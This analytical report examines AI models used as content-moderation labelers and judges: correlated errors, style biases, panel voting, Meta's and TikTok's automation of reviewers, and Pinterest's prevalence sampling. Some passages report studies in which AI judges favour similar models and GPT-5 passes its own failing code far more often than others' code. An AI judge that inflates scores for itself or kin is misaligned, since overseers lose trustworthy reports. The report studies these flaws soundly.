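Models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

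Some wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so people would probably also choose the same wrong answer more than 33% of the time. This measure also doesn't carry over to yes-or-no safety labels, because two models that both get a label wrong always give the same answer. The relevant measure for those labels is how often the models are wrong on the same items.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how strongly recent models' errors correlate when they act as judges, meaning models that assess other models' output. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers to a prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on 400 general answer pairs and 0.60 on 300 answer pairs about safety. The worked example's correlation of 0.56 is therefore realistic for strong models, although choosing between two answers is a different task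 from finding violations.

Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference labels. When a reference label is wrong, accurate judges will all disagree with it and appear to err together. Hossain and colleagues found that corrupting up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among weaker, open models. But label errors could matter more for the three stronger judges, which were right about 92% of the time on the general pairs, because a few bad labels could account for many of their apparent errors.

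*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) covers a task closer to moderation. Six models labeled nearly 98,000 posts about the 2024 US election, and crowd workers labeled 1,000 of them. On hate speech, the average kappa between pairs of models was 0.62, while kappa between individual models and the crowd's majority verdict was only 0.28 to 0.46. Shared errors among the models could explain this gap, but the crowd workers agreed with one another at only 0.32. Some of their majority verdicts were probably wrong, and the models may just have been more consistent.

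Shared errors also affect the scores that models give one another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) had nine AI judges mark the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. It measured similarity by how much two models' answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy would predict. The more similar a model was to a judge, the higher the judge tended to mark it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this reflected real differences in accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for them. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

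Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models less accurate than themselves and underrate more accurate ones. A platform could therefore reject a better classifier. If a new classifier caught all 1,000 violations and the AI labeler recognized only 900 of them, the other 100 would count as false alarms.

### Judges that react to style

Judges can also share a bias about wording that has nothing to do with harm. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 models on chatbot answers in five areas of harm, including child sexual abuse. In one test, the models compared each answer with a copy that began with an apology, so the correct verdict was a tie. Nine favored the apologetic copy, by margins of 39 to 97 percentage points. One was nearly unaffected, and one preferred the original by 49 points. Chatbots often apologize when they refuse a harmful request, so models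 from different companies have probably learned to associate apologies with safety.

The effect was much smaller in a more realistic test that compared answers from two different chatbots. Adding apologies to one chatbot's answers changed its win rate by at most 15 points, which could still reverse a close comparison.

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, in different styles. People gave the rewritten answers almost exactly the same labels as the originals. But when the answers were rewritten as stories, three of the four models judging safety missed more of the harmful ones.

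| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Harmful answers missed, as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

With 50 harmful answers, each one accounts for two percentage points, so the smaller changes could be chance. A platform that used HarmBench's judge and checked it with ShieldGemma would probably have overlooked much of the problem, while checking with Llama Guard would have exposed it. A platform can learn which judge makes a useful check by testing the candidates on the same trusted labels.

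### Whether models favor their own output

An AI labeler sometimes has to judge text it wrote, such as a chatbot's answers or synthetic training examples. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models preferred their own news summaries, and that this preference correlated with their ability to recognize their own writing.

But a model may choose its own answer because it can't tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this explanation in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), using questions where the judge's own answer was the worse one. They replaced that answer with an equally bad one from another model and asked the judge again. On open-ended requests, Llama 3.1 8B had a 39.1% chance of choosing its own worse answer, only 6.8 points higher than its chance of choosing the replacement. When they applied this check to four earlier studies,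 including the one from 2024, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) studied yes-or-no verdicts on criteria that software could check, which is closer to labeling content against a rule. On simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, only two of the 12 judges were clearly more likely to pass their own failures than those of unrelated models. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so. Models that program well make subtler mistakes, which are harder to spot, but GPT-5 was still roughly 7 to 15 times as likely to pass its own failures in comparisons of code of similar difficulty.

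A model that writes bad code because it misunderstood a problem will probably misunderstand the problem again when it checks the code, so it may approve its own mistakes without favoring its own work. For safety labels, repeated misunderstanding is a bigger concern than favoritism, because most posts are written by people and the labeler usually has no work of its own to favor.

The bias could matter more as AI-generated content spreads, but switching to another company's model may not help. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports that models share a preference for model-written text, with no detectable extra preference for their own.

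### When a judge chooses what people label

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how the selection loop can affect even a careful study with thousands of human labels. The study tested how well AI judges recognize harmful chatbot answers. An automatic judge first scored all the answers, and people labeled only those it flagged as harmful, because labeling the rest would have used up the budget on obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, people considered 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, or about 22%.

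These labels can reveal the first judge's false alarms but none of its misses. The researchers correct the reported number of harmful answers by multiplying it by a judge's precision, which can only lower it. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 answers and 22% of the flagged answers are harmful, so the corrected total is 110. If 1% of the other 9,500 answers were also harmful, the judge would have missed 95, and the true total would be 205.

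The selection also affects the main finding. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on a set balanced between harmful and harmless answers. Every harmless answer in the set was one that the first judge had wrongly flagged, and judges that share its errors would tend to flag the same ones. The four judges would probably do better on ordinary answers. The result is still a good reason not to use one of these judges to confirm another's flags.

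The same problem can affect a platform's own measurements. Pinterest, for example, samples posts by risk score and then reweights the results. The reweighting can correct for the sampling only if low-scoring posts still have some chance of being selected.

### Repeated training on model labels

Each new classifier may learn from labels that the previous one influenced, so mistakes could build up. The best-known warning is about generated text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model, then trained each successor on text the previous model had written. The output deteriorated, and rare content disappeared first.

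Sampling alone can cause this loss. If one example in 1,000 shows a particular kind of abuse, a new sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of including none. The next model then never learns about that kind of abuse and can't restore it to the data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the collapse depends on replacing the original data with model output. Their models did not collapse when they kept the original human data and added each generation's output to it.

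Labeling is different because people keep uploading new posts. A model that mislabels drone clips doesn't remove them from the platform, so a later labeler could still get them right. The warning applies more directly when models also generate the training examples, as they did for ShieldCLIP, because a rare harm may then be missing from them altogether.

Labels can still get worse over time. Suppose each generation of a classifier misses everything its predecessor missed, plus 5% of the violations its predecessor caught. After five generations, recall has fallen to 0.95⁵, or 77%. Yet measured against its predecessor's labels, every generation appears to have a recall of 95%.

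This example is pessimistic, because a new model can correct some of its labeler's mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that had already learned the task. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the smaller models averaged 79.2% accuracy and the larger ones started at 75.1%. Training on the smaller models' labels raised the larger ones to 82.5%, above their labelers, though correct labels would have raised them to 86.3%.

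The gains tended to be smaller when the labeler and the model being trained were more alike (a correlation of −0.85, or −0.35 after accounting for the gap in accuracy). This is some of the best evidence that the training loop exists. It also suggests that a platform should choose a labeler that makes different mistakes from the model being trained.

Keeping the original human labels should help prevent drift in safety classifiers too, because if a model starts letting through a known kind of abuse, its outputs will no longer match those labels. But the labels don't cover abuse that appeared later, and some become wrong when the policy changes, so a platform that doesn't update them may preserve an outdated rule.

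### Changing the labeler or its instructions

Measuring a classifier with another company's model, the simplest proposed fix, seems to help only a little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, on items that 100 people had also labeled. The average error correlation was 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60.

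Hossain and colleagues found a much lower correlation, 0.07, between leading models and small open ones on the general pairs, partly because the open models have a much higher error rate. At the two groups' average accuracies, the correlation could not have exceeded about 0.49 even if the open models had repeated every error the leading models made. Still, 0.07 is far below that limit, so a weaker model could be useful as a second opinion, though it would be a poor replacement.

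Images may be more promising, since strong models often missed different questions in the *HumanVQA* tests. But nobody seems to have measured how often a second model catches gore that the first one missed.

Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't make its errors more independent. In Kohli's experiment, step-by-step reasoning raised the average error correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered majority-vote accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on simple instructions. Reasoning can still be worthwhile where it makes an individual labeler more accurate, as it did on some custom policies.

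Rewording the instructions can change the results a lot without solving the problem. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested twelve versions of the instructions on Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. Depending on the version, it marked between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful. The study had no human labels to show which version was best. In Kohli's test, rewording hardly changed the error correlation, so new wording may make a judge stricter or more lenient but leave it with much the same blind spots. A platform should at least keep the wording fixed when it compares two classifiers, or it may mistake a change in the instructions for a change in quality.

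### What a panel of models adds

A panel combines several models' verdicts, usually by majority vote. If k models have an average error correlation of ρ, a standard formula estimates how many independent models would provide as much information:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli's nine models had a correlation of 0.391, which makes their nine labels equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Groups of ten human labels were equivalent to roughly four to six independent ones. This comparison favors people somewhat, because the same people's labels determined the correct answers.

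Hossain and colleagues' results on the 300 safety pairs show how little a panel of leading models can add.

| Panel | Effective number | Average accuracy of members | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 | 71% | 68% |
| Three Gemini models | 1.8 | 65% | 65% |
| Five small open models | 2.3 | 65% | 69% |
| All eleven | 3.1 | 67% | 71% |

The combined vote of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was less accurate than the three models were on average. The mixed panel's vote was the most accurate, but with only 300 pairs, the differences are too small to rank the panels reliably. On the general pairs, the three models' vote was 93% accurate, compared with 92% for the mixed panel.

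A panel often does worse than its best member, too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it. A platform needs trusted labels to find out which model is best, though, and without them a vote may be safer than guessing which model to use. When models labeled hate speech in the election posts that Wang and colleagues studied, votes of three models agreed with people at an average kappa of 0.43, compared with 0.38 for single models. Votes of five did slightly worse than votes of three.

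Panels work better against biases that engineers already know about, because engineers can't choose models to offset a bias that nobody has noticed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant built a panel from models that were fairly accurate or had opposing biases, such as a preference for the first or the second answer shown. It withstood changes in style better than their other panels, though apologies and the order of the answers still affected it.

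A platform could also use a panel's disagreements to find doubtful items, rather than relying on its vote to correct errors. Kohli's nine models disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, which included about 251 of the vote's 280 mistakes. People could correct most of the mistakes by reviewing only those items, but that would be about two-thirds of the total. The share is unusually high because Kohli deliberately included many ambiguous items. All nine models made the other 29 or so mistakes, so people would find those only by checking unanimous items too.

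## What platforms report after replacing reviewers

Meta and TikTok have handed much of their reviewers' work to AI systems, and both publish figures meant to show that the change is working. These figures cover real traffic, which few experiments do. But the companies produced most of the figures themselves, and the results are hard to interpret without knowing who decided which answers were correct and what the AI was compared with.

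### What Meta has handed over

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It listed "repetitive reviews of graphic content" among the jobs better suited to technology.

heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta. The company wants them to handle nine in ten such requests for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper's sources said the main motive was to help pay for Meta's spending on AI. Meta denies this.

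Halving the number of items people review doesn't necessarily halve their exposure to graphic content. Suppose reviewers handle 10,000 items a day, of which 500 are graphic. A model that takes over 5,000 items could spare reviewers all 500 graphic ones or none. Meta's announcement suggests that the company wants to move graphic content, among other work, to AI, but it gives no figure for how much graphic content reviewers still see.

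### Fewer mistakes than people

Meta's main claim is that, on average in internal tests, its new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. Meta compares each system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only if it consistently does better than current methods. The people in the claim are therefore probably ordinary reviewers, while the experienced ones supply the correct answers. This is a sensible design, but a reviewer with 14 seconds per item is much easier to outperform than a specialist.

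The 10% is also of little use for estimating recall without knowing what share of violations people found. The new systems would find 88% of violations if people had found 80%, but only 44% if people had found 40%.

Average performance can improve while performance on the worst content gets much worse. In a hypothetical example, the AI finds 10% more violations overall than human reviewers did, but only half as many of the severe ones.

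| Violations | Found by people | Found by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 9,900 ordinary | 7,920 | 8,760 |
| 100 severe | 80 | 40 |
| All 10,000 | 8,000 | 8,800 |

There is no evidence that this has happened at Meta, but the published averages can't rule it out. The more detailed results in the March announcement cover scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and adult sexual solicitation. On solicitation, the AI caught twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. These gains are so far above the later averages that other areas may have improved little. Meta gave no comparable results for gore, terrorism or CSAM.

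### Higher precision

The precision of Meta's removals has also risen, mainly on Instagram. Meta reported precision there of more than 87% for the third quarter of 2025 and about 92% by the end of June 2026, so the share of removals that were mistakes fell from almost 13% to about 8%. Facebook's precision hardly changed over the same period, going from more than 90% to about 91%.

Either better models or more cautious enforcement could explain this. In January 2025 Meta announced steps to allow more speech, and it later credited "more targeted deployment of automated systems" with reducing mistakes. Leaving doubtful posts up raises precision but lowers recall, even if the classifier has not improved.

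The figures from the two dates also don't cleanly compare people with AI. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that the replacement of half the review requests happened in 2025, so some of it may have come before Meta's first precision figures.

Automated systems can also fail suddenly. In late 2025, a bug at Meta more than doubled the number of false positives for what the company called a very brief period. Meta didn't say which system was responsible. Reviewers spread across many offices would be unlikely to double their mistakes at once unless they all received the same bad instruction.

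### Three explanations for one number

Since mid-2025, Meta has given a different explanation each time its estimate of violent and graphic content on Facebook has moved.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | Rose to 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and changed workflows |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Fell to 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
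| Second quarter of 2026 | Rose to 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

All three explanations could be right. According to the first, retraining the people who label the sample was enough to change the estimate, as it was for nudity on Instagram. A change in labeling may also explain the 2026 rise, since Meta had by then announced that AI would help measure prevalence.

When prevalence is this low, a tiny change in the labeler can shift the reported figure. The rise in 2026 was 0.05 percentage points. A new labeler that wrongly flagged five more harmless views in every 10,000 would produce the same rise with no change in what people saw. Meta reports an equal rise on Instagram, but a new labeler working on both apps would explain that as well as a war that people post about on both.

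Meta's explanation for the fall in nudity is more convincing. Prevalence on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, and Meta credits language models it deployed to close gaps in enforcement. The figure could also have fallen because the labeler wrongly flagged three fewer harmless views in every 10,000. But if Meta had changed the labeler on both apps, Instagram's figure should have fallen too, and Meta lists no change there. So the language models probably did reduce how much nudity people saw on Facebook. This is the best sign in Meta's reports that replacing reviewers can improve enforcement, though nudity is usually easier to recognize than extremism and less distressing to review than gore.

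Meta could settle the question about violence by having its reviewers and the new model label the same sample for one quarter, then publishing both results. A random sample of 100,000 views would contain about 200 violent ones, which is little exposure for a company of Meta's size.

### What Meta's staff describe

In November 2026, Meta employees described much worse results to the Guardian. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports their complaints that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay up, and that users then struggle to reach anyone who can fix the mistake. One employee who tried to raise a problem with other teams found that those teams no longer existed.

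The scale of the cuts is unclear. In Harrison Dupré's summary, some teams have been cut *to* half or two-thirds of their former staff, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) describes teams cut *by* half or two-thirds.

Meta replied with the 13% and 10% figures. It added that users can appeal and that claims of enforcement based on political affiliation are baseless.

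Both accounts could be largely true. Meta says it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items posted each quarter. Even 0.05% of 200 billion would be 100 million items, so employees could see bad removals every day while overall precision stayed at 91%. An average across all languages could also hide serious problems in some of them, and Meta didn't address this in its reply. Still, employees whose colleagues are losing their jobs have reason to notice failures more than successes, and a few anonymous accounts can't show how common the failures are.

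Outside monitoring has similar limits. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the monthly rate in 2025. Some of the increase could come from more people knowing about the group, or from the elections and other political events of those months.

These complaints are mostly about removing too much. Evidence of abuse that stays up matters more for this report. Harrison Dupré writes that her outlet, Futurism, found AI-generated videos of physical and sexual abuse that Meta failed to remove even after users reported them. These are individual cases, so they don't give a failure rate, and it isn't clear whether a person or a model rejected the reports. But if Meta's systems misclassify videos that users have reported, they are unlikely to do better with similar unreported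 videos, which they must also find first.

Some employees also told the Financial Times that Meta lacks adequate measures of how the new models perform, which Meta disputes. In March, Aswad, Carozza and their fellow co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, addressed the change in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of sparing reviewers some of the most harmful content, but urged Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones. Separate results for gore and extremist content in each major language would show whether much of the employees' criticism is justified.

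### TikTok's automated removals

TikTok publishes more about how much it has automated. The table combines figures from TikTok's quarterly reports, as cited in Pulse Kenya's *TikTok removes over 500,000 videos in Kenya for guideline violations* (2025), IT-Online (for the two middle quarters), and Elton's *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (2026). The fourth column is the difference between the second and third.

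| Quarter | Videos removed | By automation | Other removals | Later reinstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 189 million | 163.9 million (87%) | 25 million | – |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 175.3 million | 152.6 million (87%) | 22.7 million | 8.4 million (4.8%) |
| First quarter of 2026 | 184.0 million | 178.0 million (97%) | 6.0 million | 8.8 million (4.8%) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 188 million | Over 97% | Under 6 million | – |

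Removals that weren't automated fell by 74% between the end of 2025 and the start of 2026. The share of videos reinstated stayed the same. This is mildly reassuring, because successful appeals should have become more common if the additional automated removals had been much less accurate.

TikTok (2026) cites its low rate of reinstating removed videos as evidence of its accuracy. This is weak evidence because many people whose videos are wrongly removed never appeal. If a model decides the appeals, it may also repeat the original mistake, since models' errors tend to be correlated.

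TikTok's report under EU law for the second half of 2025 gives a higher figure than Meta's 91%. According to Global Dating Insights' *TikTok*, TikTok acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and later checks confirmed 97.6% of these automated decisions. But the two companies have different rules and may check their decisions differently. Global Dating Insights doesn't report who did the checking or how TikTok chose the items. If the 97.6% rate applies to all 112 million pieces of content TikTok removed, about 2.7 million decisions would have been wrong in six months.

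TikTok has been cutting staff at the same time. In 2025 it put more than 400 trust and safety jobs at risk in London. Members of a parliamentary committee asked how it would protect users, and TikTok executive Ali Law replied that the company's analysis showed a positive effect on safety. Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025) reports that TikTok did not share the data or the risk assessment behind this claim. In Sky News' *TikTok boss insists teens' safety not at risk from AI moderation*, Law said that before introducing a new system, "we satisfy ourselves" that it matches or exceeds the existing process.

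### What TikTok's moderators still see

Unlike Meta, TikTok gives a figure for moderators' exposure to graphic content. In its report for the second quarter of 2025, it said that this exposure had dropped by 76% over the past year.

The 76% figure doesn't show whether the average moderator sees less, and neither does the 60% fall in graphic removals that TikTok reported to Bloomberg. If the 76% is the fall in what all moderators see combined, and TikTok also cut 76% of its moderators, each remaining moderator would see as much as before.

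It also matters whether the figure includes contractors. Law's letter to the committee described a plan to use "AI, third parties and specialist teams", and Sky News mentions reports that TikTok would refill some of the London jobs in other countries. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) describes hundreds of job cuts in Ireland and Spain as the platforms turn to AI and move some of the work elsewhere. If TikTok counts only its own employees, sending a video to a contractor abroad would reduce reported exposure as much as having a model review it.

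Moderators employed by contractors have described serious harm. La Brèche's *Face aux contenus traumatisants, les modérateurs de TikTok se rebiffent* (2026) covers a wave of lawsuits over conditions at Majorel, which moderates TikTok videos in Barcelona. A former moderator whom the newspaper calls Léa still takes antidepressants two years after losing her job and rarely leaves home. Another, called Juan, resigned in 2024 after the videos kept replaying in his mind and he began to feel violent urges.

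These accounts are consistent with TikTok's 76% reduction, because both people had left by about the time it was taking place. The interviews with eleven London workers in Data Workers' Inquiry's *Unveiling The Invisible Lives of TikTok Data Workers in London* (2026) also date from before the 2025 layoffs. These accounts show that automation came too late for some people, who will need treatment no matter how little their successors have to watch.

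Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that moderators catch what the automated systems miss. She said that what they see includes terrorism, child sexual exploitation, rape, self-harm and animal abuse. If moderators still do the work she described, those who remain see fewer videos, but a larger share of those videos may be new or hard to judge.

Appeals have also become a larger part of the work people still do. In the first quarter of 2026, TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos, more than the 6.0 million it removed without automation, according to IT-Online. If people decided those appeals, they watched millions of videos that are not counted in the table's "other removals", although most of the reinstated videos were presumably mild.

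Moderators' total exposure to graphic content at TikTok has probably fallen a great deal. The company's own exposure figure and the removal counts both suggest this, and automating 97% of removals very likely spared moderators some exposure. It is much less certain that a typical remaining moderator, especially at a contractor, sees less graphic content each day. Spence and DeMarco's survey found the most distress among people who saw distressing content daily, so TikTok should publish the daily amount per moderator.

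### Recall on the worst content

Neither company's figures include recall for gore, extremist content or CSAM, though several could be mistaken for it. In a letter to the parliamentary committee, TikTok reports that 93% of the videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025 had no views, up from 80.1% a year earlier. The increase is a good sign about speed, but the figure covers only the videos TikTok removed. If users uploaded 1,000 violating videos and TikTok removed 500 of them, 465 before anyone watched, it would report 93% even though half of the violating videos stayed up. TikTok's claim to find over 99% of removed videos before anyone reports them also leaves out the videos it missed.

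According to the letter, TikTok removed 0.7% of the videos people published in late 2024 and 0.5% a year later. The drop could mean that TikTok is missing more violating videos. It could also mean that a smaller share of the videos people posted broke the rules, or that TikTok became less likely to remove harmless ones.

Meta's reports of child sexual exploitation rose from over 2 million in the third quarter of 2025 to over 2.6 million in the fourth. The increase could come from better detection, more abuse, more copies of the same files or more false alarms. Without an estimate of how much Meta missed, a rising count can't show that recall improved.

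Meta's prevalence estimates come closer to measuring what its classifiers miss, because they are based on a labeled sample of what users see, including posts that the classifiers passed. But prevalence counts views, so a video of abuse that 20 people share in a private group adds almost nothing to it, however severe the abuse is. The estimates also leave out any abuse that the labelers don't recognize, which will include the videos the classifiers missed if Meta now labels the sample with a model that makes the same mistakes.

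Regulators may be able to get more data than the companies have volunteered. Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands* reports that a court rejected the three companies' argument that Ofcom's requests for moderation data were disproportionately burdensome. Ofcom could ask for error rates by type of harm and language, results from tests run before the job cuts, and the amount of graphic content each moderator sees, including at contractors. If nobody has measured recall, though, someone would first have to check a sample of the content that the AI left up.

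## How much human review must remain

The size of that sample depends mainly on how rare the abuse is and how often the model wrongly flags harmless content. Pinterest has published an unusually complete design for combining model labels with a little human review, and it shows which parts of the work still need people.

### Pinterest's design

In Pinterest's daily sample, a post's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score from the models that enforce the rules. Dobi and colleagues add a tiny constant to the score so that any post with at least one view can be selected.

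Suppose one post has 1,000 views and a risk score of 0.01, while another has 100 views and a score of 0.9. Multiplying views by risk score gives weights of 10 and 90, so the riskier post is nine times as likely to enter the sample. The system then divides each sampled post's views by its chance of selection, so that the risk scores don't inflate the estimate.

In the system Dobi and colleagues describe, a language model labels each sampled post using the images, the text and a policy that experts have reviewed. Before launch, the model and its instructions must do well enough on an expert gold set. After launch, the system sends a random share of each day's sample to people, and staff retest the model on newer versions of the gold set. Dobi and colleagues don't say how large that share is, though it matters most for how much abhorrent content people have to see.

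The model typically labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each policy. According to Tian and colleagues, it replaced majority votes of three reviewers at less than a thirtieth of the cost. People had taken measurements only monthly or quarterly, so much of the model's work is measurement that nobody did before, and it didn't spare them from viewing 100,000 posts a day.

On the adult-content gold set, models roughly matched a single non-expert reviewer but did not match the experts. Their results depended heavily on the prompt. With one prompt, GPT-5's recall was 10 points lower than a single reviewer's, and its false positive rate was half a point lower. With another, its recall was 13.5 points higher than the reviewer's, and its false positive rate was 16.5 points higher.

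The random share matters because a gold set can help a platform choose between these prompts but can't show the false positive rate on real traffic. Pinterest's gold set is balanced between violating and permitted content and deliberately includes edge cases, while most real posts are nothing like a violation.

The weighting could also let abuse that the enforcement models don't recognize go unnoticed for a long time. A violating post with a risk score of 0.001 is 900 times less likely to enter the sample than an equally popular one with a score of 0.9, and it counts 900 times as much when it does. The estimate is right on average, but on most days the sample will contain no such post and the estimate will be slightly too low.

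Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, warn that measuring with the same signals used for enforcement risks "grading our own homework". Their method for quick product experiments runs some of this risk, because it estimates prevalence from model scores calibrated against language model labels. When Pinterest filtered out high-scoring posts, the quick method estimated that prevalence fell by 1.03 percentage points, while the estimate from the language model's labels was 0.70. We would expect a gap in this direction if the filter and the measurement use the same scores, but the figures are weak evidence because Pinterest altered them for confidentiality before publication.

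### Correcting the measured prevalence

The standard correction for a labeler's recall (r) and false positive rate (f) is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, after the two researchers who published it in 1978:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

With a true prevalence of 0.2%, an r of 0.9 and an f of 0.5%, the labeler correctly flags 0.18% of views and wrongly flags 0.50%, so the measured prevalence is 0.68%. The corrected figure is as sensitive to f as in the earlier example. An error of 0.1 percentage points in f changes it by about 56%, while an error of 0.03 in r changes it by only about 3%.

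Pinterest treats the correction as optional and monitors r and f instead. This is reasonable for following a trend, because a constant f adds almost the same amount to every day's figure. But a small change in f can look like a change in prevalence. Dobi and colleagues report that their samples can detect weekly changes of 5–6.5%, counting only sampling error. At a prevalence of 0.2%, a 6% rise is 0.012 percentage points, and an increase in f from 0.5% to 0.511% would look the same.

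People would have to check more than 1.5 million harmless views to measure f that precisely. Pinterest keeps the same version of the model where possible, which removes one cause of such shifts, but f can also change when people start posting different things. The problem is much smaller if Pinterest's f is far below 0.5%, but the company keeps its prevalence and error rates confidential.

### An exposure budget

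A platform can work out how many items people must view from the precision it needs. For a rate p and a margin of error e, at 95% confidence, the approximate number is:

items = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

The table uses the same example, for one kind of harm in one language.

| Purpose | Items people view | Violating items among them |
|---|---|---|
| Measure recall to within 3 points | 384 | 384 |
| Measure the false positive rate to within 0.1 point | about 19,000 | very few |
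| Find 50 violations that the labeler missed | about 250,000 | 50 |

Searching for missed violations takes a long time because only one view in 5,000 contains one. People who look only at views that the labeler passed would see little abhorrent content. But the search would take one person about 125 working days at 2,000 items a day, the upper end of the estimate for moderators.

The 384 violating items also have to be a fair sample. If staff took them from the labeler's own flags, its recall would appear to be 100%. User reports would overrepresent the abuse that users notice and dislike. A random search would need 192,000 views to find 384 violations. Pinterest's weighting made violations 6 to 11 times as common in its samples, which would cut this to between 17,000 and 32,000 views. The real number would be higher because the uneven weights make each item less informative.

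A platform that only wants to know prevalence needs fewer violating items. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the most statistically efficient way to divide human labels between harmless and violating items. Their formula gives a ratio here of about 117 to 1, so reviewers who label 19,000 harmless items would see only about 160 violating ones, which keeps their exposure fairly low.

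Lee and colleagues suggest finding this ratio with a small pilot, such as ten items of each kind. Rare abuse requires a much larger pilot, because if f is 0.5%, ten harmless items have a 95% chance of producing no false alarms. Small checks are common in research. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, checked its classifier on 164 pairs of review comments, then applied the correction to the labels on 65,704 pairs. The classifier wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 negative pairs in the check, which is consistent with an f from about 1% to 9%. For abuse with a prevalence of 0.2%, that range would make the corrected figure useless.

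### Languages, harms and new models

A platform can't safely measure r and f once and use them everywhere. Suppose f is 0.5% in English and 1% in another language, while r is the same in both and the true prevalence is 0.2% in both. If the platform applies the English rates to both languages, it will report a prevalence of 0.76% in the other language, nearly four times the true figure. It might then tighten enforcement against that language's speakers, even though abhorrent content is no more common there than in English.

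Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that using one set of error rates for two models could produce a confident result that the better model is worse. The two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered the same exam questions, and a judge model marked their answers. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as r − f, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In biology, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when marking Qwen's answers and 0.09 when marking Gemma's.

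These were exam answers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to moderation. But models make different mistakes on Bengali posts than on English ones, so the same problem seems likely. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a version of the correction that uses separate error rates for different parts of the data. This avoids the bias, but people still have to measure the rates for each part.

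Measuring recall for two harms, gore and extremist content, in 20 languages takes 384 violating items for each of the 40 combinations, or about 15,000 in total. A reviewer can check each view for false positives under both rules at once, so those checks take 380,000 mostly harmless views, or 190 working days for one person. A random search for missed violations in every language would take about 5 million views, or roughly 11 years of one person's work, so most platforms will do it only where they have a reason to worry. This budget has to exclude CSAM, because most platforms can't lawfully keep a test set of it.

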